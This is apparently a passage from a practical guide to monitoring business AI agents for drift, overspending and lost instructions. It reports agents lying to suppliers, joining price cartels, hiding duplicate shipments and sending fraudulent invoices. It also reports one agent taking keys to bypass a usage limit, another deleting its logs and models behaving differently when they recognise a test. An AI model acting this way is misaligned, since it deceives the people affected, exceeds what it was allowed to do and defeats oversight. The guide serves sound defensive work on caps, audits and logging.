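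Estimates of how often ordinary summaries lose instructions vary widely. The summarising methods that Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested kept only 17% of the instructions on average. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, found that 81% survived in 44 real coding sessions. The first test was harder because it hid a single line in about 100,000 tokens of other material and relied mostly on small open models. Many of the instructions in the coding sessions also described the program the user wanted, and summaries rarely lose those. The summaries dropped 6.2% of feature requests, but 36.8% of instructions about what the agent should leave alone.

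Salle and colleagues also gave newer models a long programming task with three rules against cheating. On average, about one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Yet for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, more frequent compaction did not measurably change the quality of the finished work. If the same holds for invoices, an operator who checks only whether they go out correctly and on time could miss the loss of a rule.

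Where a rule is placed makes a large difference to whether the agent still follows it after compaction. Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, the text that the software supplies at every step. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule came from a user's message, and by 45 points when it came from a memory entry. Yue had given her instruction in the chat. OpenClaw supplies AGENTS.md to the model at every turn, so the company should put its lasting rules there.

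For temporary instructions, the software can instead keep a separate list and add it back after each compaction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that such a list preserved over 90% of instructions. In Chen's tests, adding the rule back took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. The policy engine should still enforce any rule that matters, because it runs outside the agent, where compaction cannot remove the rule.

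### A new model in the same job

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a useful test of what a new model changes, because every model does the same job. Each model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email, setting prices and dealing with complaints over 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Its score is the money it has at the end. In a competitive version, several models run machines at the same location.

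In September 2026, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) compared new models with their predecessors.

| Upgrade | Average final balance | Change in conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 | $11,182 to $9,235 | Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its competitive games; Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and always rejected it |
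| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Sol | $9,619 to $14,428 | GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers, which Andon Labs had never seen a GPT model do |

A company that looked only at the balance would have been pleased with GPT-6 Sol and disappointed with Opus 5.5. The balance is also noisy. Opus 5.5 earned $1,947 less than Opus 5, but Andon Labs gives a margin of ±$2,094 for Opus 5 alone. The change in Opus's attitude to cartels is much clearer, although the two versions played against different competitors.

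In Vending-Bench 2, the model is told that only its final balance counts, which probably encourages barely honest tactics. The outreach agent also works towards sales, so the wholesale company should test each new model with a prospect who asks what other customers pay. If the model invents a price, that is a reason to reject the upgrade, even if the new model gets more replies.

Behaviour can also change when the model's name does not. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) lists hardware faults, errors in the code that selects each word, and the way providers batch requests as causes of varying output. Using a dated model version does not prevent these problems, so the company has to monitor the agent's results as well.

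### Notes that turn into rules

An agent's memory can turn a one-time exception into a standing policy. Suppose a customer, Keller Foods, asks in March for ten extra days to pay an invoice because its bookkeeper is ill, and the head of accounts agrees. The invoicing agent records "Keller Foods: allow ten extra days". In September the agent still allows the extra days, although nobody agreed to a permanent change.

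An agent can also preserve bad conduct in its notes. In Vending-Bench 2, Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments. A model that later reads such a note cannot easily tell it from an instruction the owner approved. Yue's uncertainty about the "be proactive" lines shows that even an expert can lose track of what an agent's files contain.

### A business that outgrows its rules

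Some drift occurs while the agent does what it did before. If the wholesale company shortens its payment terms from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the agent's instructions, every new invoice gives customers 16 days too many. Invoices also become wrong when a tax rate changes or a customer moves its headquarters abroad and the instructions stay the same. Rerunning old tests will not reveal the problem, because the expected answers are out of date too. Somebody has to compare real invoices with the current contracts, prices and tax rules.

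A change in circumstances can also push an agent towards a different method. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. One, running on Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that its email providers blocked them. It then switched to the payment service Stripe and invoiced strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately. This was an uncontrolled trial with an unusually crude instruction, but it is a good reason to review an agent's other permissions whenever something blocks its usual method.

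### Does the goal itself drift?

Goal drift means that an agent gradually starts to pursue something other than its assigned aim. The best-known example is Project Vend, in which Anthropic and Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office. The first version, which ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, lost money and at one point claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, better tools and an AI manager called Seymour Cash. The shop became much more successful, but staff sometimes found in the morning that the manager and the shopkeeper had been chatting all night about "eternal transcendence".

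Anthropic eventually stopped this with firmer instructions. It also found that making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price, was among its most effective changes. The AI manager helped much less, partly because it ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. An operator who uses a second model to watch for drift should therefore choose a different model from the one the agent runs on.

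Agents do not always get worse over long runs. Andon Labs reports that the best models in Vending-Bench 2 use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deterioration. They are still far from expert level. GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, while a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to an Andon Labs estimate reported by Epoch AI.

In the compaction experiments and in Bottleneck Labs' invoicing case, the agents kept working towards their goals but ignored or lost the limits on how to pursue them. For a business, this is the more likely problem, and it is harder to notice because the agent still appears productive.

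Measurements of drift can be misleading. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) filled an agent's context window with the same text over and over and found that its answers became less distinctive. The effect disappeared with varied text, at least up to 150,000 tokens, so it was caused by the repetition rather than the length of the context.

### The stability index as a checklist

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that drift reduced agents' task success from 87.3% to 50.6% in a simulation of 847 workflows. Rath modelled how groups of agents might behave over time and did not take the figures from deployed agents, so they are not a reliable guide to how quickly a real agent drifts or how much damage this does.

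The paper is more useful for its Agent Stability Index, which combines twelve measures in four groups. Each measure runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfectly stable.

| Group and weight | What the index measures | What the invoicing company could check |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency of responses, 0.30 | Similarity of answers to equivalent inputs; stability of reasoning; match between confidence and accuracy | Whether two equivalent orders lead to equivalent invoices |
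| Tool use, 0.25 | Which tools the agent calls, in what order and with what values | Ledger searches per invoice; typical amounts |
| Coordination between agents, 0.25 | Agreement; messages per handover; whether agents keep to their roles | Nothing, since its two agents do not work together |
| Behavioural boundaries, 0.20 | Length of output; new kinds of error; how often people intervene | Length of emails; number of corrections by staff |

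Rath averages the three measures in each group, multiplies each average by the group's weight and adds the results to get the index. A drift alert follows when the index is below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

A single index can hide a serious problem. Suppose every measure is at 1, and then staff have to correct almost everything the agent does, so the measure for human intervention falls to 0. The index drops by only 0.20 ÷ 3, or about 0.07, to 0.93, and no alarm sounds. The company should therefore track each relevant measure separately and treat Rath's list as a set of suggestions.

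### A fixed set of test cases

The company can start with 60 test cases drawn from past orders and emails, with names and amounts changed. The head of accounts writes down the correct result for each. Most cases should be ordinary, but some should be awkward, such as the two Hartmanns, a partial payment and a customer who demands a discount. At least one task should be long enough to trigger compaction, since Yue's small test inbox never did.

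The agent works through these cases on a copy of the system before any change to its model, instructions, skills or connectors. It repeats them every Monday, even if the company has changed nothing, because a provider may have made a change.

Each test case needs more than one run because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Nicholson sent identical prompts to two small models at temperature 0, the setting that should make output most repeatable. GPT-4o-mini produced about one distinct answer for every four runs, and Llama 3.1 8B about one for every eleven. Both models are old, and Nicholson counted even harmless differences in wording. A test for the invoicing agent should therefore ignore the phrasing of an email and check the customer, the amount, the tax, the due date and the recipient.

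Even a reliable agent will fail some tests by chance. If it passes each of 60 cases 98% of the time, it has a 30% chance of passing them all in one run (0.98^60). In each round of testing, the company can run every case five times and investigate any case that fails at least three times. An unchanged agent would trigger an investigation in fewer than one in 100 rounds. If a change makes the agent fail a particular case 80% of the time, the company will detect it in 94% of rounds.

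The cases should also look like real work, because models can recognise tests. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in Vending-Bench 2. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the model knew it was in a test and recalled details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap, placed only small orders and lost the wholesale discount. A model that is unusually cautious in a test may pass it and then act differently at work. Realistic cases reduce this problem but can't rule it out, which is one reason to check real invoices as well.

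### Version records

A failed test is much easier to explain if the company knows what has changed since the last successful one. The software should store the following with every task:

- the exact model version, and the model that writes the summaries if it is a different one
- a hash and a saved copy of the instruction and memory files
- the versions of OpenClaw and of every skill and connector
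- the tool descriptions that the agent received from suppliers' servers

The model that writes the agent's summaries is easy to overlook, but switching to a cheaper one could change the agent's behaviour even if its main model stays the same. In one of Chen's comparisons, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's.

### Checking random invoices

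Tests cover only the situations somebody thought of, so a person also needs to check a random sample of the agent's real work. The 40 invoices a week that already go to a reviewer do not count towards this sample, because the company's rules select them for being large or unusual.

Suppose the company accepts an error rate of 1%. Each month a bookkeeper checks 200 random invoices against the original orders and current prices, and raises an alarm if at least five are wrong. At a true error rate of 1%, the expected number of errors in the sample, written λ, is 200 × 0.01 = 2. If errors are rare and independent, the Poisson approximation gives the chance of an alarm:

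P(5 or more errors) = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2 + λ³/6 + λ⁴/24)

The terms in the brackets correspond to finding zero, one, two, three and four errors. For λ = 2 they add up to 7, so the chance of an alarm is 1 − 0.1353 × 7, or about 5%. Such an alarm would be false, since the agent is no worse than the company accepts. If the true error rate rises to 3%, λ is 6 and the terms add up to 115, so the chance of an alarm is 1 − 0.00248 × 115, or about 71%.

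With a larger sample, you can detect the same change more reliably. The thresholds below keep false alarms reasonably rare. The reading time is based on three minutes per invoice.

| Invoices checked per month | Reading time | Errors that trigger an alarm | Chance of alarm at 1% errors | At 2% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 (ten a week) | 2 hours | 2 | 7% | 21% | 37% |
| 200 | 10 hours | 5 | 5% | 37% | 71% |
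| 400 | 20 hours | 8 | 5% | 55% | 91% |
| 800 | 40 hours | 14 | 3% | 73% | 99% |

The ten random invoices a week that the reviewer already reads are too few to detect drift quickly. Going from 200 to 400 a month takes another ten hours and raises the chance of noticing a 3% error rate within a month from 71% to 91%. If the company keeps checking 200, its chance of at least one alarm over two months is 92%. The main benefit of the larger sample is therefore earlier detection, and whether that justifies the extra hours depends on how much harm a month's delay would do. The agent sends about 1,700 invoices a month, so about 50 would be wrong at a 3% error rate, compared with 17 at the accepted rate.

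A false alarm rate of 5% a month gives a 48% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The first response to an alarm should therefore be to check another batch, unless the errors already found are serious.

These calculations assume that the bookkeeper notices every mistake. If she catches only 60% of them, a true error rate of 3% looks like 1.8%, and the chance of an alarm at 200 invoices falls from 71% to 29%. Giving her deliberately wrong invoices to check, like those in the approval queue, can show what share she catches.

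Errors with a common cause are not independent. If the agent applies the wrong tax rule to every Austrian customer, for example, a sample may contain several of these invoices or none. Two errors of the same kind are a good reason to check all similar invoices, even though the total is below five.

### Comparing the agent's actions with a baseline

The company can also detect drift by counting what the agent does, without reading any invoices. It first records these counts for a few normal weeks, after checking that the agent's work in those weeks was correct. It then looks for unusual changes in figures such as ledger searches per invoice, reminders per late customer and invoices held for approval.

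Suppose 10% of 400 weekly invoices, or 40, normally go for approval. If each invoice independently has a 10% chance, the weekly number has a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 6. It should be between 28 and 52 in about 19 weeks out of 20. A week with only 15 could mean that customers placed smaller orders or that the approval rule has stopped working, so somebody should find out which. Real orders vary with the season, so the company may need a wider range in December.

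The company should count likely substitutes for an action as well as the action itself. After Project Vend's AI manager arrived, discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop revenue. If the invoicing agent stops offering discounts, the company should check whether it has started suggesting later payment dates instead.

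The baseline should also include how much work the agent does. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on a newer Andon Labs test, describes how GPT-6.2 Astra ranked first by average profit without selling anything, because it lost less money than the others. An invoicing agent could similarly reduce its errors by leaving difficult orders unbilled. For the outreach agent, the company should track messages per prospect and opt-out requests, since a rise in either may be the first sign that polite follow-ups are becoming pestering.

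### Reviewing and resetting memory

The agent's owner should review changes to its memory and instruction files once a week. A program can mark the differences, so this takes a few minutes. Each note should have a date, a source and an expiry date. The note on Keller Foods would then read "ten extra days for the March invoice, approved by the head of accounts, delete after 30 April".

Facts already stored in other systems, such as a customer's address, do not belong in the agent's memory, because the copy will eventually be out of date. The owner should look closely for notes that set rules with words like "always" or "never", and either approve each rule and move it to the operating instructions or delete it.

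Once a month, the company replaces the agent's memory with the last approved version plus any new notes that the owner wants to keep. Before doing so, it runs the test cases once with the current memory and once with the approved one. If only the current memory produces errors, one of the recent notes is probably responsible. Deleting the whole memory would be simpler, but the agent would lose useful information, such as which customers need a purchase order number on their invoices.

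### Tracing a change to its source

An alarm from a test, a sample or a count shows that the work has changed, but often not why. To find the cause, the operator can rerun a case that went wrong on the copy of the system, changing one thing at a time. Each version needs several runs, because an error can also disappear by chance.

| What the operator changes | Likely source if the error disappears |
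|---|---|
| Goes back to the previous model version | The model |
| Restores the approved memory and instruction files | Accumulated edits |
| Gives the agent the same case as a new, short task | An instruction lost through compaction |

If the error remains in all three versions, the operator should compare the agent's instructions with the company's current prices, contracts and tax rules. If those match, the operator should check the tools next, starting with the suppliers' servers that the company cannot hold at a fixed version.

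## Capping what the agent can spend

A weekly check can catch drift, which builds up over weeks, but an agent can run up a large bill between checks. The best-known case, from Mandiant's September 2026 report, did not involve an attack. An agent at a financial-services company was reconciling ledger entries when it hit a corrupted value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) reports that the agent kept trying to correct the record, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour and running up about $50,000 in cloud charges. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) also puts the charges at about $50,000.

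The company lacked a hard cap, which stops the agent's work once its spending reaches the limit. An alert would have told the company about the bill too late.

### Why long runs cost more than they seem

Providers charge for the text that goes into a model as well as for the text that comes out. The runtime sends the whole conversation again at every step, so the operator pays for the early text many times. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, the first step sends 2,000, the second sends 4,000, and the total for n steps is

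2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + n) = 1,000 × n × (n + 1)

Ten steps use 110,000 input tokens, and 100 steps use 10.1 million. At an illustrative price of $3 per million tokens, the cost rises from $0.33 to $30.30, which is about 92 times as much for ten times as many steps.

Caching reduces this cost. Many providers keep the processed beginning of a text for a while and charge less for it if the next request starts with the same text. If repeated text costs a tenth of the normal price, that discount applies to 9.9 million tokens in the 100-step run, and only the 200,000 new tokens are charged at the full rate.

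| Steps | Input tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110,000 | $0.33 | $0.09 |
| 100 | 10.1 million | $30.30 | $3.57 |

The long run is now much cheaper, but it still costs about 41 times as much as the short one. The discount disappears if the beginning of the text changes, as it does after compaction, or if the agent pauses for longer than the provider keeps the text.

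Repeated text can make up most of a bill even at a discount. *GPT-5.6*, a post on OpenAI's forum by a user of the programming agent Codex, describes a session that made 25,000 calls and produced no result. The user counted 9.31 billion tokens over a longer period and at first called them "billed tokens", then found that 97.9% were cached repeats. At the illustrative prices above, those repeats would cost about $2,700, and the remaining 2.1% would cost about $590 if it was all new input.

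Some providers also charge a higher rate for requests above a certain size. *The 272K Tripwire* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that OpenAI charged $5 per million input tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, but $10 for every input token in a request that exceeded 272,000 tokens. If each step added 2,000 tokens to the input and nothing was cached, step 136 would cost $1.36 and step 137 would cost $2.74. OpenAI later lowered Codex's default limit to 258,400 tokens, which kept ordinary sessions below the threshold.

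An agent can spend money while it waits. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* describes a mode in which Codex restarted the model 0.03 seconds after every turn to check whether an outside process had finished. The model reread a context of hundreds of thousands of tokens for each check. In an archive of 3,808 sessions, the 52 that used this mode accounted for half of all input tokens. When the invoicing agent is waiting for a customer's reply, it should therefore end the task and let the mail server start a new one when the reply arrives.

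### How spending gets out of control

The ledger agent got stuck in a retry loop, which seems to be the most common pattern. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) collected 63 confirmed cases of overspending from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects. Retry loops were the largest group (27) in a wider set of 110 entries that also includes missing features and feature requests. Khan searched for failures, so the collection can't be used to estimate how common they are, and two people sorting the entries agreed only moderately on the groups. The largest loss was about $2,150, so the $50,000 case is far from typical of the cases users report publicly.

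Agents can also start subtasks, each with its own growing text. In *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, rulestack reports that one prompt kept an agent running for 23 hours. About two thirds of the tokens went to 22 long-lived helper agents.

In a more extreme case, a Codex user asked on 10 July 2026 for a check of one module's user interface, without setting a spending limit. *OpenAI Agent Spends $78,000 Unsupervised, Deletes Logs* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agent created 826 subtasks, switched to a more capable model without asking, and extended the work to login systems, audits and release preparation. The $78,000 is an uncertain estimate. One group of 104 subtasks recorded 147.9 billion tokens, which would cost about $740,000 at Sol's normal input price, almost ten times the estimate for the whole run. Most of those tokens were probably cached repeats, but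 the bill is hard to reconstruct because the agent deleted most of its logs.

Two agents can also keep each other running. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues describe two agents whose conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost 18 cents at $3 per million tokens. The ledger agent, by contrast, was making about 250 calls a minute. The cost of a loop depends much more on its speed and the price of each pass than on how many days it lasts.

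An agent with access to a cloud account can order machines that keep costing money after it stops making calls. In May 2026, a hobbyist's agent set out to scan DN42, a volunteer-run experimental network. A server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done the job, according to *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026). The agent instead ordered five large machines from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Each time the deployment failed, it repeated the whole order, adding duplicate machines. The bill reached $6,531 in about 24 hours, though AWS later reduced it to $1,894.

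Outsiders can deliberately increase an agent's bill. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes efforts to mislead the agent and waste its outgoing traffic, which AWS charges for. The outreach agent faces a similar risk, because a hostile website could lead it through an endless series of pages.

Automatic top-ups let an agent keep spending when an empty account would otherwise stop it. In *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*, Lichtenberg (2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, discovered a $1,000 charge after a weekend of programming with an agent. His AI account automatically added $1,000 whenever it ran out. His employees needed approval to exceed their spending limits, but he had no limit. Small charges are easier to miss. In *AI makes mistakes, too*, Albergotti (2026) describes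 returning from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, more than 20 times on some days.

Thieves who steal a model key can run up a bill without using the agent. Mandiant reports that UNC6780, the group behind the March attack on LiteLLM, stole credentials for AI services. Mandiant also describes relay servers that attackers use to pool accounts on commercial AI platforms and get around billing limits. A stolen key is therefore useful even to people who have no interest in the victim's data.

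Slow overspending can cost more than any of these bursts. *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Amazon accidentally spent $1.8 million on Claude for routine programming tasks and did not notice for nearly five months. That is about $12,000 a day, which a company of Amazon's size can easily overlook.

### Limits within one run

The simplest controls are runtime limits that don't depend on prices. The runtime could stop the invoicing agent after 60 steps or 20 minutes per task and prevent it from starting subtasks. OpenClaw's default limit of 48 hours per attempt is much too long here. At the rate it was spending, the ledger agent would have spent about $2.4 million in that time.

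A limit on repeated calls may never apply if it only blocks identical ones, because an agent trying to fix a record may change its request slightly each time. It is safer to count failures per tool and per record, and to stop after three. Ordinary code can retry temporary errors, such as a server that is briefly unavailable, with increasingly long pauses and without running the model. A corrupted value will still be corrupt at the next attempt, so the agent should report it and move on to the next order.

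If an agent can start subtasks, the operator has to limit both how many each task can start and how many levels of subtasks are allowed. If each task can start five subtasks and the number of levels is unlimited, there can be 25 subtasks at the second level and 125 at the third.

### A hard cap before each call

Steps vary in price, so the operator also needs a cap on the money spent. The reliable way to enforce this cap is to check it before each call. A counter estimates the most that the next call could cost and blocks the call if that exceeds what is left. After the call, it replaces the estimate with the actual cost. At an average of $3.33 a call, a $100 cap would have stopped the ledger agent after about 30 calls, or about seven seconds.

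Khan tested this with real model calls. With a very low cap, a program that counted costs only afterwards overspent in all 30 runs. With a single agent, counters that checked before spending never overspent, and four lines of ordinary code were enough to do this.

Agents working in parallel also need a lock on the budget counter, which makes each subtask wait until the counter has subtracted the previous one's estimated cost. Without a lock, two subtasks could check the budget at the same moment when €10 is left and each make a call costing €8, spending €16 in total. In Khan's test of this situation, the counter overspent in all 30 runs without a lock and never with one.

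The weak point is the estimate, because the software can measure the input but has to allow for the longest answer the model may give. Khan's default method set aside four to six times what calls cost. The counter returns the difference after each call, so only the last part of the agent's budget goes unused, but that part is a large share of a small cap. Some models also produce hidden reasoning, which providers charge for but the usual limit on answer length does not cover. For these models, the operator should first set the provider's own limit on reasoning and use the counter as a second defence.

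The company should set caps per run, per day and per agent. Vaughan (2026) points out in *Rollout Token Budgets in Codex CLI* that a cap on each call is not enough, because a cap high enough for the largest task hardly restricts the small ones. In August 2026, a test version of Codex gained a token budget that all the agents in a session share. The software reminds the agents of the budget from time to time and aborts their work when it runs out.

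The best place for the counter is in the intermediary that adds the real keys to the agent's requests. Every paid call, including the outreach agent's company lookups, needs a key and so has to go through that intermediary.

### Prepaid accounts and provider limits

A counter can't cap spending if the agent can find another key. *My codex session hit its subscription limit* (dev112, 2026) describes ten Codex sessions analysing images and videos under a fixed-price subscription, with orders to keep working until the batch was complete. When one session used up its allowance, it wrote programs that took OpenAI and Google keys from a settings file in the same folder and called both companies' pay-per-use services. The OpenAI calls alone used 62.2 million tokens in a day and cost about $453. Codex's log of its own requests contained none of these calls because separate programs had made them.

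The developer had forbidden the agent to use ChatGPT's website but had not thought to mention the paid services. An instruction not to use them might have helped, but denying the agent access to the keys would have been more reliable.

This case is also the clearest evidence on provider limits. The account had a $600 spending limit, alerts at 80% and 100%, and a $600 monthly maximum for automatic top-ups. July's bill was $812.47, and three top-ups that month totalled $329.25. dev112 concluded that the limit had worked as a notification, but did not claim to know how OpenAI had implemented it. One account cannot show how every OpenAI limit works, and OpenAI may have changed this one since.

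Providers differ, so the operator should test each limit. One way is to set a $5 limit on a test account, spend past it, and record whether calls start to fail and how long the charges take to appear. A limit based on late billing data also takes effect late. The ledger agent was spending about $830 a minute, so a ten-minute delay would have cost more than $8,000.

Some cloud limits do stop work. Khan recommends budget actions in Amazon's model service, Bedrock. These actions can withdraw access automatically when spending reaches a threshold, but they can't set separate budgets for agents within one session, and they don't cover other providers.

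Billing data can also be wrong. On 17 July 2026, an AWS customer who normally paid about five cents a month saw a running total of $2.5 billion (Toohey, 2026, *An AWS bug turned a 5-cent bill into $2.5 billion*). An automatic stop based on that figure would have shut down a harmless system. The company's own counter is therefore the better trigger for everyday stops, with the provider's limit as a backup.

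The simplest backup is a separate prepaid account for each agent and provider, with automatic top-up off and no spare card on file. Once the balance is gone, the provider should refuse further calls, whoever makes them, and the operator should also test this. Ideally, the agent should have no permission to order cloud machines. If its job requires them, a quota of one small machine takes effect immediately and does not depend on billing data.

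The table shows why one kind of limit is not enough. Its entries are judgements based on the published accounts.

| Case | Step, failure and subtask limits | Counter at the intermediary | Prepaid balance without top-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledger agent | Stop it | Stops it | Stops it when the balance is gone |
| Codex run with 826 subtasks | Stop it | Stops it | Stops it when the balance is gone |
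| DN42 machines | Probably stop the repeated orders | Misses it: machines cost money between calls | Misses it if the cloud account sends bills afterwards |
| Programs using keys from a file | Miss it | Stops it only if no real key is within reach | Stops it, separately for each provider |
| Thief with a stolen key | Miss it | Misses it | Stops it when the balance is gone |

These limits cover only the cost of running the agent. Money the agent loses through mistaken payments or credits needs separate limits.

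### A circuit breaker that calls a person

A circuit breaker automatically halts the agent after repeated failures or abnormal activity, often long before spending reaches a cap. The invoicing agent normally spends about 40 cents in ten minutes, so one trigger could be spending €5 in that time. Another could be failed tasks for three different orders in a row, since a fault that affects several orders probably lies in the ledger or a connector.

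The breaker then hands the case to a named person. A useful message might read: "Stopped after three failed attempts to read order 5203. Spent €0.85. Invoices up to order 5202 sent. No invoice half-finished." As with approval requests, the software should compile this message from its own records.

Only a person should be able to restart the work. If OpenClaw's background turn restarted the failed task every 30 minutes, each run would get a new allowance, and a cap of €3 per run could still let it spend €144 a day. A daily cap would limit the total, but it's better for the software to mark the order as blocked until somebody has looked at it.

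### Setting a cap from normal usage

The company can measure the agent's normal costs over the same weeks as its drift baseline, as long as those weeks include a month-end. All the figures here are invented, based on 80 tasks a day and 22 working days a month.

| Invoicing agent | Average | Highest legitimate figure | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per task | 10 | 34 | 60 |
| Cost per task | €0.25 | €1.60 | €3 |
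| Cost per day | €20 | €34 | €60 |
| Cost per month | €440 | €520 | €700, as a prepaid balance |

Each cap is between about 1.3 and 2 times the highest legitimate figure. Setting the per-task cap at a level that 99% of tasks stay under would stop about four legitimate invoices every week. The per-task cap is 12 times the average, while the daily cap is three times the average, because the cost of single tasks varies a lot but cheap and expensive tasks largely balance out over a day.

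Each cap also limits losses that the others would allow. If a fault affected all 80 tasks, they could cost €240 in total without any task exceeding its €3 cap, but the daily cap stops the work at €60. If the agent wasted money every day but stayed just below €60, the prepaid balance would run out after 12 days. Without the monthly limit, the company could overspend by €40 a day indefinitely, much as Amazon did on a larger scale. The owner should also check the cost per completed invoice once a week, since it can double without reaching any of these caps.

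Different kinds of work need different caps. In *How 20 Vercel AI SDK tickets drove the agent cost gap*, Dolezal (2026) compared two programming agents on the same 49 tasks. Claude Code cost an estimated $44.00 in total and Codex $27.29. The entire gap came from the tasks with the widest scope, and Codex was slightly more expensive on the smaller ones. For the wholesale company, a customer's dispute over three old invoices may reasonably cost ten times as much to handle as a routine invoice, so the two should have separate per-task caps.

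The outreach agent, whose company lookups normally cost €75 a week, needs both a spending cap and a limit on the number of lookups. If the price rose from 5 cents to 20, a limit of 2,000 lookups would still let the agent spend €400, whereas a cap of €120 would stop it after 600 lookups. But if the price fell to 1 cent, €120 would pay for 12,000 lookups, far more than the job requires.

Spending caps need updating as the agent's costs and usage change. OpenAI's *Asana cuts model costs 76x in browser tests with GPT-6.1 Sol* gives an average of $0.47 per run for an improved browser agent, which implies about $36 before the change. A cap set for the old version would let the new one waste as much money as dozens of normal runs cost. Usage can also rise quickly for good reasons. At the growth rate Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, spending would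 pass a cap of three times the average in about seven weeks. A wholesaler's invoices won't grow that fast, but the company should still recalculate its caps every quarter and after any change of model, price or workflow.

### When a cap stops legitimate work

Suppose orders are unusually complicated on the last day of the month, and the agent reaches its daily cap after 55 of 80 invoices. If the other 25 average €840, the company sends €21,000 in invoices one day late. At 6% interest a year, the delay costs about €3.50. A cap that occasionally stops legitimate work is therefore a cheap safeguard for ordinary invoices, but the calculation would be different for an agent that had to file a tax return by midnight.

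Stopping in the middle of an invoice is a bigger problem. The agent may have created the invoice in the ledger but not emailed it, and after a restart it may create a second one. The company can largely prevent this by adding a lower threshold. At €50, the software starts no new tasks and keeps the last €10 for finishing current ones. The tool that creates invoices should also check whether the order already has one. If so, the tool should send the existing invoice unless the mail server has already accepted it.

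Somebody has to be able to raise the cap on a busy day. The head of accounts, for example, could check what the agent has spent money on and then add €30 to the cap. The increase should expire at midnight. The agent may request an increase but must not be able to grant it. If the head of accounts has to raise the cap every month-end, the company should set a separate, higher cap for those days.

A shared cap also lets outsiders stop the company's billing. Anyone can write to the billing mailbox, and a few hundred long emails could use up the €60 before the agent sends that day's invoices. The company can prevent this by reserving €40 of the daily budget for invoices and €20 for replies, so that too many emails would delay only the replies.

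## Monitoring, stopping and repairing the agent

After a circuit breaker halts an agent, somebody has to find out what the agent did, repair any damage and decide when to restart it. The agent's own account may be wrong, and it may take different steps if it repeats the task. The company therefore needs separate software to record the agent's actions as they happen.

### What to record

A good log lets a stranger reconstruct a run without asking the agent or anyone who was there. It records the execution path, including any human approval, which Kaptein and colleagues count as a step. It also records a few other details. The example here is the €6,200 invoice to Hartmann Logistics.

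| What to record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Agent and the person behind it | Invoicing agent, run 2291; permissions granted by the head of accounts |
| Version | Model version; hashes of the instructions and memory; skill and connector versions |
| Inputs | Order 5188; full text of the customer's email from the day before |
| Action | Send this invoice, with its hash, to this exact address |
| Rule applied | First invoice to a new customer: hold for approval |
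| Approver | Office manager, 10:42, after phoning the customer |
| Verified result | One invoice for order 5188 in the ledger; mail server accepted the message at 10:43 for one recipient |

The log should contain the text the agent read, because a web page may have changed by the next day. It should also include the actions the policy engine refused. All this makes the log as sensitive as the ledger, so the company should strip out keys, let only a few people read it and set a date for deleting old entries.

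Official guidance on the first row is still in progress. NIST, the US standards agency, published a concept paper (NIST, 2026) asking for views on identifying, authorising and auditing agents, and on non-repudiation, which means that nobody can later credibly deny an action. The project would look at ways to trace an action to the agent's own identity and then to the person who delegated the permission, according to Biometric Update. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. In October NIST was still setting out design principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The company does not need to wait for the final guidance, because each of its agents already has its own accounts.

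To test the log, the company can give the entries for a random run to a colleague from another department. She should be able to write down who received what, which rule allowed it and who approved it. If she has to ask somebody, the log is missing a field.

### Checking results at the source

The data in the last row of the table must come from a source other than the agent or its connector, because either can give a misleading report, as *Agents of Chaos* and the postmark-mcp case showed.

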